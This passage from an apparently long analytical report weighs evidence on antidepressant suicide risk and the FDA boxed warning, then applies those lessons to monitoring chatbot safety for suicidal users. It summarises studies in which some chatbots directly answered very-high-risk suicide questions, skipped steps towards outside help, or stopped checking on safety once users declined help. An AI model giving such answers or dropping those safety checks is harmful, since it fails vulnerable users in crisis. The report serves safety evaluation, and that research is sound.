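The result for under-25s narrowly missed significance on the main outcome, with a confidence interval starting at 0.97. For suicidal behaviour alone, the odds ratio was 2.30 (1.04 to 5.09). A direct comparison between ages is more convincing. The odds ratio for under-25s was 2.05 times that for everyone older (1.26 to 3.34), and when the researchers treated age as continuous, the odds ratio fell by 2.6% with each year of age. That was a post hoc analysis, but a pattern this strong would be hard to get by chance. In their reply in Regulation, Stone, Mosholder and Hammad call the adult findings "unambiguous".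 That fairly describes the trend with age but is a bit strong for the estimate in young adults, which depends on 85 cases.

In this analysis, the odds ratio for suicidal behaviour at ages 25 to 64 was 1.03 (0.68 to 1.58), so the apparent benefit in that group was limited to suicidal thoughts. The abstract gives 0.87 for that group, but the detailed results show that 0.87 is for everyone aged 25 and over.

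The age pattern also helps show whether the excess among young people is real or only reflects more disclosure. If patients on antidepressants were only mentioning suicidal thoughts more often, you would expect an excess at every age, and a larger one for thoughts than for acts. Stone and colleagues found neither pattern. They also found the largest increases among young people treated for conditions other than depression, who had less reason to become more talkative as a depression lifted. This is a good argument against the disclosure explanation, although the estimates for those young people are very imprecise.

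The comparison of individual drugs is much less reliable. Citalopram had an odds ratio of 2.11 and sertraline 0.51, but the citalopram trials had only seven cases on placebo, and the confidence interval for citalopram runs from 0.90 to 4.94. These results are weak grounds for preferring sertraline. A ranking of chatbots based on so few events would mostly reflect chance.

### A trial built to test a warning

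Pooling old trials makes the best of data that researchers collected for another purpose. A regulator can also order a new trial, as the FDA did with two drugs that help people stop smoking, varenicline (sold as Chantix) and bupropion (sold for this purpose as Zyban).

Concern about varenicline began with anecdotes in the press and on websites, and with case reports to the FDA, according to *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline* (Davies and Thomas, 2016). In 2009 the agency put a boxed warning about serious psychiatric effects on varenicline and bupropion and told the manufacturers to run a large trial. Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues (2016) reported the results of that trial, EAGLES, in *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers*.

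The trial enrolled 8,144 smokers in 16 countries, about half of them with a current or past psychiatric disorder. The researchers randomly assigned them to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or placebo for 12 weeks and followed them for another 12. To hide who was getting which treatment, they had everyone take two kinds of tablet and wear a patch every day, with at most one of the three containing a drug. At every visit, trained interviewers asked about psychiatric symptoms and gave the C-SSRS, so the trial didn't depend on people bringing up symptoms themselves.

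The main outcome was any moderate or severe event from a list of 16 kinds, including agitation, panic, hallucinations and suicidal ideation. Anxiety, depression, hostility and feeling abnormal counted only if severe. The researchers chose 2,000 people per treatment so they could estimate a 75% increase in the rate of these events to within about 1.6 percentage points.

| | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
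|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome, no psychiatric disorder | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Main outcome, psychiatric disorder | 6.5% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Suicidal ideation or behaviour on the C-SSRS, everyone | 34 of 2,005 | 19 of 1,995 | 23 of 2,002 | 32 of 2,001 |

Among smokers without a psychiatric disorder, varenicline looked slightly safer than placebo. Among smokers with one, events were more common on both drugs than on placebo, by 1.6 percentage points for varenicline (−0.4 to 3.6) and 1.8 for bupropion (−0.2 to 3.8). Neither difference was statistically significant, but the intervals include increases of nearly 4 points.

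In December 2016 the FDA removed the boxed warning about these effects from both labels (FDA, 2016). It said the risk was lower than it had suspected but still present, especially in people with a history of mental illness. Bupropion kept a boxed warning about suicidality because it is also an antidepressant.

"Not significant" here could mean that there was no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. Beard, Jackson and colleagues (2021) tried to distinguish these possibilities using Bayes factors in *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events from varenicline, bupropion and nicotine*. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit an increase of the expected size with how well they fit no difference. By convention, a value below one third is reasonable evidence of no difference, and a value between one third and 3 is inconclusive. For smokers without a psychiatric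 disorder, the value was 0.08 for both drugs. For those with one, it was 0.52 for varenicline and 0.71 for bupropion, so even this trial couldn't settle the question for the people most likely to be harmed. Several of the researchers worked for the drugs' makers, which makes it more notable that they reported this.

EAGLES was also much less informative about suicidality than about psychiatric events in general. In the group with psychiatric disorders, 25 people on varenicline had moderate or severe agitation and only five had moderate or severe suicidal ideation, so the main outcome mostly measured events other than suicidality. On the C-SSRS, the numbers for varenicline and placebo give a risk ratio of 1.06, with an interval of about 0.66 to 1.7, which is reassuring but doesn't exclude a two-thirds increase in risk. The only suicide was in the placebo group, and the researchers say the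 trial lacked the power to detect a difference in deaths. They had also excluded smokers at imminent risk of suicide.

Still, EAGLES replaced years of argument over case reports with a fairly precise answer to a slightly different question. Its results were published seven years after the boxed warning, a delay that would be far too long for a product that changes as often as a chatbot.

### What a large platform can detect

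A chatbot company can have far more participants than any drug trial. If it split 100 million users into two equal groups, it could use one week of chats to detect a rise from 0.150% to 0.152% in the share of users whose chats show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

In principle, researchers could also detect a 12% rise in suicides over eight weeks among those 100 million people, but only if they could check everyone's death records, and far fewer people will agree to that. If 100,000 did, we would expect about two suicides among them in eight weeks. Even in the adult antidepressant trials, where the suicide rate was nearly four times the general US rate, Stone and colleagues found only eight suicides among 99,231 people. The odds ratio was 2.13, with an interval from 0.41 to 10.99, so the drugs might have more than halved suicides or multiplied them by about eleven.

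To detect a doubling of suicide deaths, a study that follows people for eight weeks needs 1.1 million people per group, while one that follows them for a year needs about 170,000. A large company or a national health service could run the year-long study if it could keep people on the same chatbot version for that long. Hospital treatment for a suicide attempt is a more practical outcome to measure because it is more common than death.

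A bigger study doesn't remove a bias in disclosure, just as it doesn't remove the classifier's errors, and it can make a small bias look like proof that one chatbot is less safe. If people are 5% more likely to mention suicidal thoughts to one of two equally safe chatbots, a study with 100,000 users of each would find a ratio of about 1.05, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.31. With 50 million users of each, the interval would shrink to 1.04 to 1.06. Once a study is this big, researchers should spend money on regular questionnaires and on checking the classifier rather than on adding users.

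A company should also say in advance how large an increase would matter. Otherwise it can call a trivial difference "significant" in a huge study, or call the product safe because a small study found nothing. To show that a chatbot doesn't raise the rate of expressed planning or intent by more than a fifth, a study needs about 260,000 people per group, even if the chatbot has no effect.

### Outcomes that developers could share

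Most developers can't recruit on that scale for a study with proper questionnaires, but several of them together might. A trial with 300 people per group has only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. Pooling four such trials raises the chance to about 80%, provided they measure the same thing.

Chatbot studies don't currently measure suicidal thinking in the same way. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a 2026 pilot study, 8% of participants triggered an automatic safety alert, and staff who reviewed the alerts found that none of these participants met the criteria for being contacted. Another company's software might have flagged 2% or 20% of the same people, so pooling alerts across studies would be pointless.

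To be pooled, studies need to share a threshold for severity as well as a list of symptoms. The Cochrane review *Antidepressants for smoking cessation* (2023) concluded that bupropion increases psychiatric side effects, although more than 95% of its data on them came from EAGLES, which had found no significant increase. The results probably differ because the review counted events of any severity, while the main outcome in EAGLES left out mild ones.

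The template that Mengesha and colleagues use for monitoring AI incidents would be a reasonable start. Researchers who use it must state the population, system, outcome and period before they count anything. For suicidality, developers could agree to give every participant the C-SSRS at the start and after 4, 8 and 12 weeks, and to record deaths from any cause and hospital treatment for suicide attempts. They should report how many people in each group fall into each category, including zeros, using the same age bands.

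Sharing anonymised individual records with an independent team would be better still. Stone and colleagues had each participant's age, so they could trace the effect by year of age, which they couldn't have done with only the totals from the 372 trials.

Researchers also need to know which studies exist. Most of the adult antidepressant trials were unpublished, and the published ones seldom mentioned suicidality. The FDA could include them all because companies have to tell it about nearly every trial they run in the United States. Chatbot developers have no such duty for ordinary products, and even for therapy chatbots there are few trials to collect. According to Public Citizen (2026), the FDA had not approved any AI psychotherapy chatbots by early February 2026. If developers had to enter each study in a public register before it started, studies with bad results would be much harder to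 leave out.

Researchers should pool trials that compare a chatbot with a waiting list separately from trials that compare a new model with an old one, even when the outcomes are the same, because an average of the two has no clear meaning. Chatbots probably differ from one another more than antidepressants do, so a random-effects model is the safer default within each group. Researchers should also report each product's results beside the average, in case one product is much worse than the rest.

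## What the boxed warning did to treatment

After the FDA pooled the results for young patients, it had to decide what to tell doctors and parents. A warning can prevent harm by making doctors more watchful, but it can also frighten people away from a treatment they need. There is good evidence that antidepressant use among young people fell after the warning. Some researchers and campaigners also treat it as settled that more young people died as a result, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

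### The wording and the vote

Regulation (2026) reprints the original warning, which gives the 4% and 2% risks and adds, "No suicides occurred in these trials." In it, the FDA told doctors to weigh the risk against the patient's need, to watch closely for suicidality or unusual changes in behaviour, and to ask families to watch too. A guide handed out with prescriptions suggested seven visits in the first three months: weekly in the first month, every two weeks in the second, and once at the end of the third.

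The FDA's boxed warning left doctors free to prescribe the drugs. They can still give children antidepressants that the FDA has approved only for adults, and often do, according to a patient guide by Ignite Healthwise.

The sentence about suicides is true but only somewhat reassuring. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, point out that most of the trials excluded actively suicidal patients and that participants saw clinicians unusually often. Patients outside the trials might therefore do worse.

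The FDA's advisers voted 15 to 8 for the boxed warning. Supporters wanted a warning that no prescriber could overlook, especially as fluoxetine was the only antidepressant the FDA had approved for depressed children. Opponents feared that doctors and parents would avoid the drugs and leave dangerous depression untreated. The advisers agreed that the drugs should stay available to children. After the vote, the FDA promised stronger warnings but had not yet committed to a box, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Will Strengthen Antidepressant Warnings; “Black Box” Not Certain*.

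A prominent warning also had a clinical purpose. A doctor whose patient becomes suicidal two weeks into treatment may conclude that the drug isn't working yet and raise the dose, which could make things worse if the drug is the cause. Stone, Mosholder and Hammad consider preventing this mistake the main purpose of the box (*In Defense of the Boxed Warning*, 2026).

When the FDA extended the warning to young adults in 2007, it added that depression and some other psychiatric disorders themselves raise the risk of suicide. Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* called this addition unusual. The addition addressed the opponents' worry, but it came more than two years after the first boxed warning.

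### Harm and benefit on the same scale

A parent reading the original box learned about the risk, but not how many patients the drugs help. Bridge and colleagues estimated both in a 2007 meta-analysis of 27 trials in people under 19. Theirs is the analysis behind the figure of one extra suicidal patient for every 143 treated. It gives these results, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Condition | Extra patients who improved, per 100 treated | Extra patients who became suicidal, per 100 treated |
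|---|---|---|
| Depression | 11 (7 to 15) | 0.9 (−0.1 to 1.9) |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 20 (13 to 27) | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Other anxiety disorders | 37 (23 to 52) | 0.7 (−0.4 to 1.8) |

For every depressed young person who became suicidal because of the drug, about 12 improved because of it. But the two outcomes aren't equally important. "Improved" usually means that a clinician rated the patient as much better, and half of the depressed patients on placebo improved too. Among depressed children under 12, only fluoxetine did better than placebo.

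The benefit was largest for anxiety, which complicates one argument for the warning. Stone and colleagues argue that when a patient has an anxiety disorder or mild depression, the drug is more likely than the illness to make them suicidal. If so, doctors who became more cautious with these patients prevented some suicidality. But if Bridge and colleagues are right, patients with anxiety who went without the drug also missed the largest benefit.

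### How far treatment fell

Most of the better studies of the warning use an interrupted time series. Researchers measure something at regular intervals, work out the trend before an event, and project that trend forward. They then compare the projection with what happened.

Suppose that 2.0% of a region's teenagers took antidepressants in 2000, and that the share rose by 0.1 percentage points a year to 2.3% in 2003. A warning appears in 2004, and by 2006 the share is 1.9%. If the old trend had continued, the share would have been 2.6% in 2006, so the estimated effect is a fall of 0.7 points, or 27%. Comparing 2006 with 2003, without accounting for the trend, would give a fall of 17%.

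This method handles slow changes well because they are already part of the trend. But if antidepressant use was about to level off at 2.3% anyway, the effect of the warning was 17%, not 27%. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else that happened at the same time.

In *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) used the records of 11 US health plans from 2000 to 2010 to compare antidepressant use after the FDA's warnings with a projection of the earlier trend. They left out the period from late 2003 to the end of 2004, when the FDA was issuing advisories and the press was covering them heavily. By the end of 2006, antidepressant use was 31% below the projection among adolescents, 24% below among people aged 18 to 29, and 14% below among those aged 30 to 64.

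Spielmans and colleagues object that antidepressant use among adolescents changed by less than one percentage point, and that it levelled off rather than plummeted. Both points are compatible with a 31% shortfall from the earlier trend. The figures imply that about 1.55% of adolescents were taking an antidepressant, when the trend would have led to about 2.25%. The gap of 0.7 points is nearly a third of the expected users. Because the projection kept rising, the gap would widen even if use stayed level.

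Other studies found similar results. In *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) searched for every study of what followed the warnings and kept the 11, out of 34, whose designs met their criteria for reducing bias. Seven of the 11 found that antidepressant treatment fell by 20% to 50%, according to The Hospitalist. Four, covering more than 12 million patients, found that visits for depression and new diagnoses fell by 20% to 45%.

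It is harder to tell how much of this the box caused. The press coverage and the lawsuits began before the warning, so a frightened parent in 2005 might never have seen the label. Stone and colleagues also point out that several popular antidepressants were losing their patents. Drug companies cut promotional spending on antidepressants by about 35%, or $800 million, between 2004 and 2006. In 2005, prescribing fell in every age group up to 54, as you would expect if companies were advertising less.

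Antidepressant use among adults in the study by Lu and colleagues fell by 14%, which gives a rough estimate of the effect of marketing and everything else apart from the warnings. If those factors reduced adolescents' use by the same amount, adolescents' use still fell by a further 19% or so. This probably underestimates the effect of the warnings, because the FDA had also issued an advisory about adults in 2004, and some adults will have stopped treatment because of the news about children. The warnings and the publicity together very likely reduced treatment, but nobody has separated the effect of the boxed warning from that of the news coverage.

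### Whether doctors watched patients more closely

The FDA wanted closer monitoring, so more visits would have been the clearest sign that the warning had worked. The 2024 review found only one study that measured visits. Fewer than 5% of young patients had the recommended number, both before and after the warning.

*Frequency of Provider Contact After FDA Advisory on Risk of Pediatric Suicidality* (Morrato, Libby and colleagues, 2008) used insurance claims for 27,370 children and adolescents who started an antidepressant for a new episode of depression. Of these patients, 5% met the FDA's seven-visit schedule. A looser standard of three contacts in about three months was met by 60% of patients overall and 80% of those who saw a psychiatrist. The share meeting each standard did not change after the FDA's first advisory.

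The study's dates make it poor evidence about the boxed warning. It compares the periods before and after the October 2003 advisory, and the last patients entered in March 2005, when the boxed warning had barely reached the packaging. The FDA published the seven-visit schedule only in 2005. So the study shows that a general call for "close supervision" didn't lead to more appointments. It can't show whether the boxed warning did, or whether doctors asked better questions at the appointments they already had.

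Soumerai and colleagues, quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, acknowledge that one study is limited evidence and urge caution about monitoring. Some summaries omit this caution. The American Pharmacists Association's *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* reports the 5% figure without it, next to a tally of the review's findings: 35 unwanted outcomes, eight neutral ones and none that the FDA had intended. The tally is less impressive than it looks because the 35 findings come from at most 11 studies, many of which follow the same fall in treatment in the same country at the same time. The review also had only one study of the intended benefit, so it was unlikely to find much of it.

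### Whether suicide attempts increased

Lu and colleagues also looked for a rise in suicide attempts. Hospitals often failed to record whether an injury was deliberate, so the researchers counted poisonings by psychiatric drugs that led to hospital or emergency care. By the end of 2006, these were 21.7% above the projection among adolescents (95% confidence interval 4.9% to 38.5%) and 33.7% above it among young adults (26.9% to 40.4%). That was two extra poisonings per 100,000 adolescents and four per 100,000 young adults, or about 77 among 2.5 million people. Poisonings did not clearly change among older adults.

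Critics have attacked the measure itself. Lu and colleagues reported that about 80% of such poisonings are suicide attempts, but that figure came from the Canadian part of an earlier validation study. In the American part it was 67%. The measure also misses about 60% of real attempts. Two researchers from the validation study co-wrote a response to Lu and colleagues. They argued that the measure was unsuitable and listed five other data sources that showed no rise in attempts or suicides.

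These are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers, but a measure that is equally inaccurate every year wouldn't produce a sudden jump by itself. Something would have had to change around 2005, such as how hospitals coded poisonings or how many people misused these drugs. Spielmans and colleagues also find it illogical that fewer prescriptions would lead to more poisonings by psychiatric drugs. The five other data sources are a better objection than this one, which isn't strong because the category includes many drugs other than antidepressants.

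The results for boys and girls are harder to explain away. Antidepressant use fell further among adolescent girls (35%) than among boys (26%), so if lost treatment caused the extra poisonings, you would expect a larger increase among girls. Instead, girls' poisonings rose by 1.7%, with an interval from −3.4% to 6.9%, while boys' roughly doubled. Young women and young men had similar increases, so the pattern doesn't hold at every age, but the original warning was about adolescents.

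The size of the effect is also odd. For every 100,000 adolescents, there were two extra poisonings and about 700 fewer people on antidepressants. If lost drug treatment explains the whole increase, the drugs would have to prevent one poisoning for every 350 adolescents who take them. In randomised trials, however, roughly one more patient became suicidal for every 143 given the drugs. The increase in poisonings and the trial result could both be real if the drugs are risky in the first weeks and protective later, or if the harm came from losing contact with doctors. The poisoning data don't show whether either explanation is right.

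The 2024 review has the same problem, because it also uses poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts. Three of its 11 studies found abrupt increases in poisonings or suicide deaths. Soumerai, Lu and others worked on both the review and the 2014 study, so the review isn't a fully independent check.

### Whether more young people died

The claim about deaths goes back to a 2007 paper by Gibbons and colleagues. They reported that the US youth suicide rate rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004, the largest annual rise since 1979, and linked the increase to falling antidepressant prescriptions. In the Netherlands, prescriptions to young people fell by 22% between 2003 and 2005 while suicides rose by 49%.

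The FDA ordered the box in October 2004, too late to explain a rise in American suicides over the whole of that year. Its advisories came earlier, but Gibbons and colleagues' own graph shows prescriptions dropping in 2005, after suicides rose. They also predicted 44 more suicides among children under 15 in 2005 than in 2003, but there was no substantial increase. The Dutch percentage came from a rise from 34 deaths to 51, numbers small enough to change a lot by chance, and the following year there were 48 deaths even though prescriptions fell again.

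Lu and colleagues found no change in suicides in any age group after the warnings. They followed deaths until 2008 in a population of more than seven million. But only about two adolescents per 100,000 died by suicide each year, so the researchers could have missed a modest increase.

National figures include far more deaths, but the change they show depends on which years you compare. Stone and colleagues write that the suicide rate among girls aged 10 to 14 fell by 46% between 2004 and 2007, while prescribing was down. They accuse their opponents of choosing convenient periods, but the rate for girls was exceptionally high in 2004, so starting there makes the fall look larger. The table uses their own published rates to compare 2007 with two other baselines. The baseline in the last column is a straight line through the 1999 to 2003 rates, extended to 2007.

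| Group | 2007 against 2004 | 2007 against 2003 | 2007 against the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 10–14 | −46% | −5% | −18% |
| Girls aged 15–19 | −30% | −8% | +8% |
| Boys aged 10–14 | −29% | −30% | −20% |
| Boys aged 15–19 | −13% | −5% | +10% |

The suicide rate in 2007 was lower than in 2003 for all four groups. For older teenagers, who account for most of the deaths, it was also higher than expected from the earlier trend. Both sides can therefore find support in the same death certificates, one by comparing 2007 with 2003 and the other by comparing it with the trend. The trend comes from only five years of data, so an excess of 10% could easily be chance.

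Projections become less trustworthy the further they extend. Psychiatric News' *Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings* describes a 2020 study that followed suicide deaths until 2017. Among people aged 10 to 19, the rate had fallen from 6.4 per 100,000 in 1990 to 4.2 in 2002. If it had kept falling in a straight line, it would have reached about 1.4 by 2017. Even if the rate had stayed at 4.2, two thirds of the deaths in 2017 would count as excess against that projection. It seems unlikely that the rate would have fallen that far without the FDA's warning.

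Soumerai and colleagues considered the opioid epidemic, social media and the 2008 recession as other explanations and remained confident in their findings, according to Patient Care Online (2024). Their argument is reasonable for the first few years, since neither the recession nor mass use of social media by teenagers can explain a sudden change in 2005. But most of the increase in youth suicide came later, and the 2005 warning explains the later trends poorly. Among girls the increase began around 2013, when prescribing had recovered. Among boys the rate has dropped sharply since 2018, although prescribing followed a similar course in both sexes.

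Prescribing fell more in Britain. Spielmans and colleagues describe a study by Wheeler and colleagues, who found that antidepressant prescriptions to young people fell by 40% to 50% between 2003 and 2005, after the British warnings. The suicide rate among 12- to 17-year-olds had been declining since 1993 and kept declining at the same pace. The trend in hospital admissions for self-harm didn't change either. If lost treatment caused many deaths within a year or two, they should have shown up in the British data, so a large effect is hard to believe, though a small one is still possible.

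### Who went without, and for how long

All of these are ecological studies, meaning they compare totals for whole populations, so they can't show whether the people who died were the ones who lost treatment.

In Manitoba, Canada, antidepressant prescribing to young people fell and suicides rose after the Canadian warning in 2004, but the two changes may have happened mostly to different people. Between 74% and 85% of the young people who died by suicide from 2003 to 2005 were Aboriginal. Figures from earlier years suggest that few Aboriginal young people who died by suicide had received any psychiatric care, so Spielmans and colleagues doubt that many had been on antidepressants to begin with.

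When his forecast failed, Gibbons similarly argued that the important question was whether the most severely ill children were still getting treatment, which national totals can't answer. Kafali and colleagues later looked at this using a national household survey from 2000 to 2011. The share of young people on antidepressants fell from about 2.25% to 1.75% after the warning and was back to its earlier level by 2009. They found no decrease among children whose parents described them as severely impaired, but the survey probably included too few of these children to rule out a small one.

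Valluri and colleagues studied insurance claims for 40,309 young people newly diagnosed with depression. The share who got an antidepressant within six months fell from 42% to 35%, but it did not fall significantly among those with major depression. The share who had psychotherapy rose from 64% to 67%. Spielmans and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors responded sensibly, by prescribing less to those who needed the drugs least and offering more therapy.

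This is probably too optimistic, because the percentages include only diagnosed patients, and diagnoses were falling. An earlier study cited by The Hospitalist found that primary care doctors diagnosed 44% fewer new cases in children. If diagnoses fell by 30%, from 1,000 to 700, and the share of patients in therapy rose from 64% to 67%, the number in therapy would still fall from 640 to about 470. The number on antidepressants would fall from 420 to 245. Therapy could become more common among diagnosed patients while many more depressed teenagers got no help. The 2024 review is more convincing here than its critics, since several of its studies measured diagnoses and visits directly.

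Prescribing recovered, though researchers disagree about when. Kafali and colleagues date the recovery to 2009, and Stone and colleagues to between 2010 and 2012. In the health plans that Lu and colleagues studied, adolescents' use was still below its 2004 level at the end of 2010. If use would have kept rising without the warning, a return to the 2004 level still left a shortfall. But the old growth rate isn't necessarily the right target, because some of that growth came from marketing and from drugs that had not been shown to work in children. In any case, the shortfall didn't last. Prescriptions to people aged 12 to 17 rose by another 43% between 2016 and 2022, and young people's antidepressant use is now well above its level before the warning.

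A change in prescribing also wouldn't directly affect most people who die by suicide. Stone and colleagues cite research in which only about 30% had any contact with mental health services in their last year, and more than a third had no contact with health care of any kind. The warning might still have affected people outside treatment if the publicity around it discouraged them from seeking help, so 30% isn't a strict upper limit on the share it could affect.

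### The dispute in 2026

The psychiatrist Richard Friedman called for the box to be removed in 2014, and Soumerai and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the FDA consider replacing it with a routine warning. In spring 2026, Khan, Arora and Prasad argued in Regulation that the box had increased youth suicide. In the version published by the Cato Institute, the think tank behind the magazine, they urge the FDA to remove it "to prevent further unnecessary deaths". They say any necessary information about the risk could go in the ordinary warnings section of the label.

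In their reply that summer, Stone and colleagues dispute nearly every step of this argument. Their case against a large rise in deaths is strong, but their defence of the box is less consistent. They write that moving the warning to the ordinary section wouldn't encourage prescribing, because there is no published evidence that doctors give less weight to warnings there. They also write that the risk is important enough to need the prominence of a box, but a box protects patients no better than an ordinary warning if doctors give both the same weight.

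A companion article from the Cato Institute concedes that an effect of the warning on suicide rates is difficult to show. It proposes that the FDA remove the box, let prescribing return to normal and see what happens. That would produce another before-and-after comparison with all the weaknesses of the first. The meaning of "normal" is also unclear, since young people already take more antidepressants than before the warning. The FDA could learn more by testing different wordings of the warning on randomly chosen doctors and parents and measuring what they understand and do.

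People still often misunderstand the current wording, even in government. In testimony to Congress, the US health secretary claimed that the box on SSRIs warns of "suicidal, homicidal behavior". The box doesn't mention homicide, and Dawson and Pies (2026) call the statement inaccurate in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* They conclude from studies of individual patients that antidepressants are protective overall in adults and don't increase suicide deaths in the young. Such studies avoid the ecological problem because researchers know who took the drug. But most of them don't assign treatment at random, so confounding by indication can still distort the results.

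Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, announced in October 2026 that it was adding a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour to the leaflets in antidepressant packs, along with a card for patients (*Antidepressants*, 2026). It acted after patients and families complained that the existing leaflets did not make the risk clear enough. The new measures cover patients of all ages. The regulator stresses that the risk is not new, and that people should not stop taking their medicine without first talking to a health professional.

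The boxed warning is still in force in the United States, and the FDA does not appear to have decided to change it. The agency has held a private listening session with people and groups who had petitioned it about antidepressants. Public Citizen's *Presentation at the FDA’s Virtual Listening Session With Antidepressant Petitioners* describes one petitioner's contribution, but that petition, from November 2025, was about the drugs' effects in pregnancy. The FDA's July 2025 expert panel on SSRIs was also about pregnancy.

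## Deciding what to do about a chatbot signal

Two decades after the FDA put a boxed warning on antidepressants, researchers still disagree about whether it did more good than harm. One reason is that the warning went on every package, which left no group without the warning for comparison. A chatbot company can test a change on some of its users first. It also has more options than adding a warning label, from rewording a reply to withdrawing a model.

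The company should decide how it will respond to a signal before it has a result to argue about. A sensible procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the outcome and the threshold for acting before anyone sees the data. A company might commit itself to act if a model adds more than two cases per 1,000 users, in any age group over 12 weeks, of suicidal behaviour or of ideation with a plan or intent.
2. Check the measurement. An apparent increase may come from a classifier that makes more mistakes on one model's conversations, or from a model that people confide in more.
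3. Look for the same result in other data, preferably with a different team and a method that has different weaknesses.
4. Estimate how many people in each age group the product harms and how many it helps.
5. Choose the narrowest response that deals with the harm.
6. Set a date to review the response, and write down what result would end it.

A company shouldn't always wait for the third step before acting. A weak signal is enough to justify adding a question about safety to a chatbot's replies, because the company can add it this week and remove it next month. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use needs better evidence.

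The company also needs a rule for unclear results. Suppose a study finds three extra cases per 1,000, with a confidence interval from one fewer to seven more. The estimate is over the threshold, but the result is compatible with no harm. The company should enlarge the study and add an easily reversible safeguard rather than wait for statistical significance.

### A safeguard that helps teenagers and harms adults

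All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100,000 users of a chatbot mention suicidal thoughts in a year, and long conversations about suicide make some of them worse. The company introduces a cut-off, so that the chatbot gives a helpline number and ends the conversation when someone mentions suicide.

This prevents five suicide attempts per 1,000 teenagers and one per 1,000 adults. But it makes 10% of the teenagers and 20% of the adults stop using the chatbot, which might have persuaded them to see a doctor or tell a friend. They don't call the helpline either, and their risk of a suicide attempt rises by one percentage point.

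| | Teenagers | Adults | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who mention suicidal thoughts | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Attempts prevented | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| Users driven away | 2,000 | 16,000 | 18,000 |
| Extra attempts among those users | 20 | 160 | 180 |
| Net effect | 80 fewer | 80 more | No change |

An analysis of everyone together would show no effect from the cut-off. The company's own records would be even more misleading, because the extra attempts all happen among people who have left.

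Suppose the company instead tries a gentler version, in which the chatbot keeps talking, asks whether the person is safe and suggests people to contact. This prevents only 60% as many attempts as the cut-off but drives away only 5% of each group. The result is 50 fewer attempts among teenagers, which is worse than with the cut-off, and eight fewer among adults, which is much better. The best policy is therefore to use the cut-off for teenagers and the gentler version for adults, as long as the company can tell them apart. If its age check mistakes 10% of adults for teenagers, the benefit to adults disappears.

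The added risk for people who leave is the least certain number. Varying it from zero to two percentage points changes the cut-off's effect on adults from 80 fewer attempts to 240 more, but changes the gentler version's effect only from 48 fewer to 32 more.

A trial might not settle this. If 2% of the adults would attempt suicide without any safeguard, the expected number of attempts in a trial with 40,000 adults in each group would be 800 without the cut-off and 840 with it. Chance could easily produce that difference. The company may have to choose without knowing, and for adults the gentler version is the safer choice.

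### How safeguards perform in tests

A company can train a safeguard into the model or add it to the app, for instance as a filter. Businesses that build their own products on the model through its application programming interface (API) may get only the safeguards trained into it. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), mostly from the research organisation RAND, measured how much difference this makes. In March 2026, they put 30 questions about suicide to five models, asking each question 100 times through the consumer app and 100 times through the API.

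Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. The models directly answered the very-high-risk questions 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% of the time in the apps. For high-risk questions, the figures were 80.1% and 48.4%. The API tests used no added instructions or filters, so many real products probably fall between the API and app results. The researchers worry about a child who confides in a video-game character whose developer added no safeguards.

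A low rate of direct answers isn't always good, because someone who says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice needs an answer. Grok answered that request directly every time through the API but never in its app. The app may still have offered a helpline, because the researchers didn't count a redirection alone as a direct answer.

On 9 October, the day the study came out, TIME published *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), which covered research finding that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The research appears to be *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test by the data company Scale AI. Clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 conversations and listed what a good reply to each should do. The median model of the 25 tested met 71.4% of these criteria, weighted by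 importance, and the best met 88.4%.

The models rarely wrote anything harmful, but they were worse at taking useful steps. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content, 70.3% for directing people to help and 46.0% for calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one recommended step towards outside help.

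Only 5.5% of those conversations included no route to a human at any point, or about 2% of all the crises the models had recognised, so TIME's summary makes the result sound worse than it is. Like other vignette studies, the test measured the quality of replies, not their effect on users.

Scripted users in these tests usually don't turn down help, although real people often do. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject to medieval history.

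Nepal and colleagues found that every chatbot recommended outside help, 99.7% of the time in its first reply. They used explicit disclosures and counted any suggestion to contact someone. The Scale AI result looks worse, but Rein and colleagues included vaguer distress and looked for the particular steps that clinicians had specified.

After the first refusal, Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. In all five pairs of old and new versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

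Persistence isn't a good measure of safety by itself. In a study by Nepal and colleagues, the Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked in only 0.7% of its replies once the user had changed the subject. Of the 8,818 replies that urged someone to get help, only 2% asked what was stopping them. The researchers tested the models through an API, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

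### Comparing the responses

| Response | Who it affects | What it costs if the signal is false |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw or retrain the model | Every user | Some users lose what they regard as a companion |
| Limit long sessions | Heavy users | Someone may lose company on a bad night |
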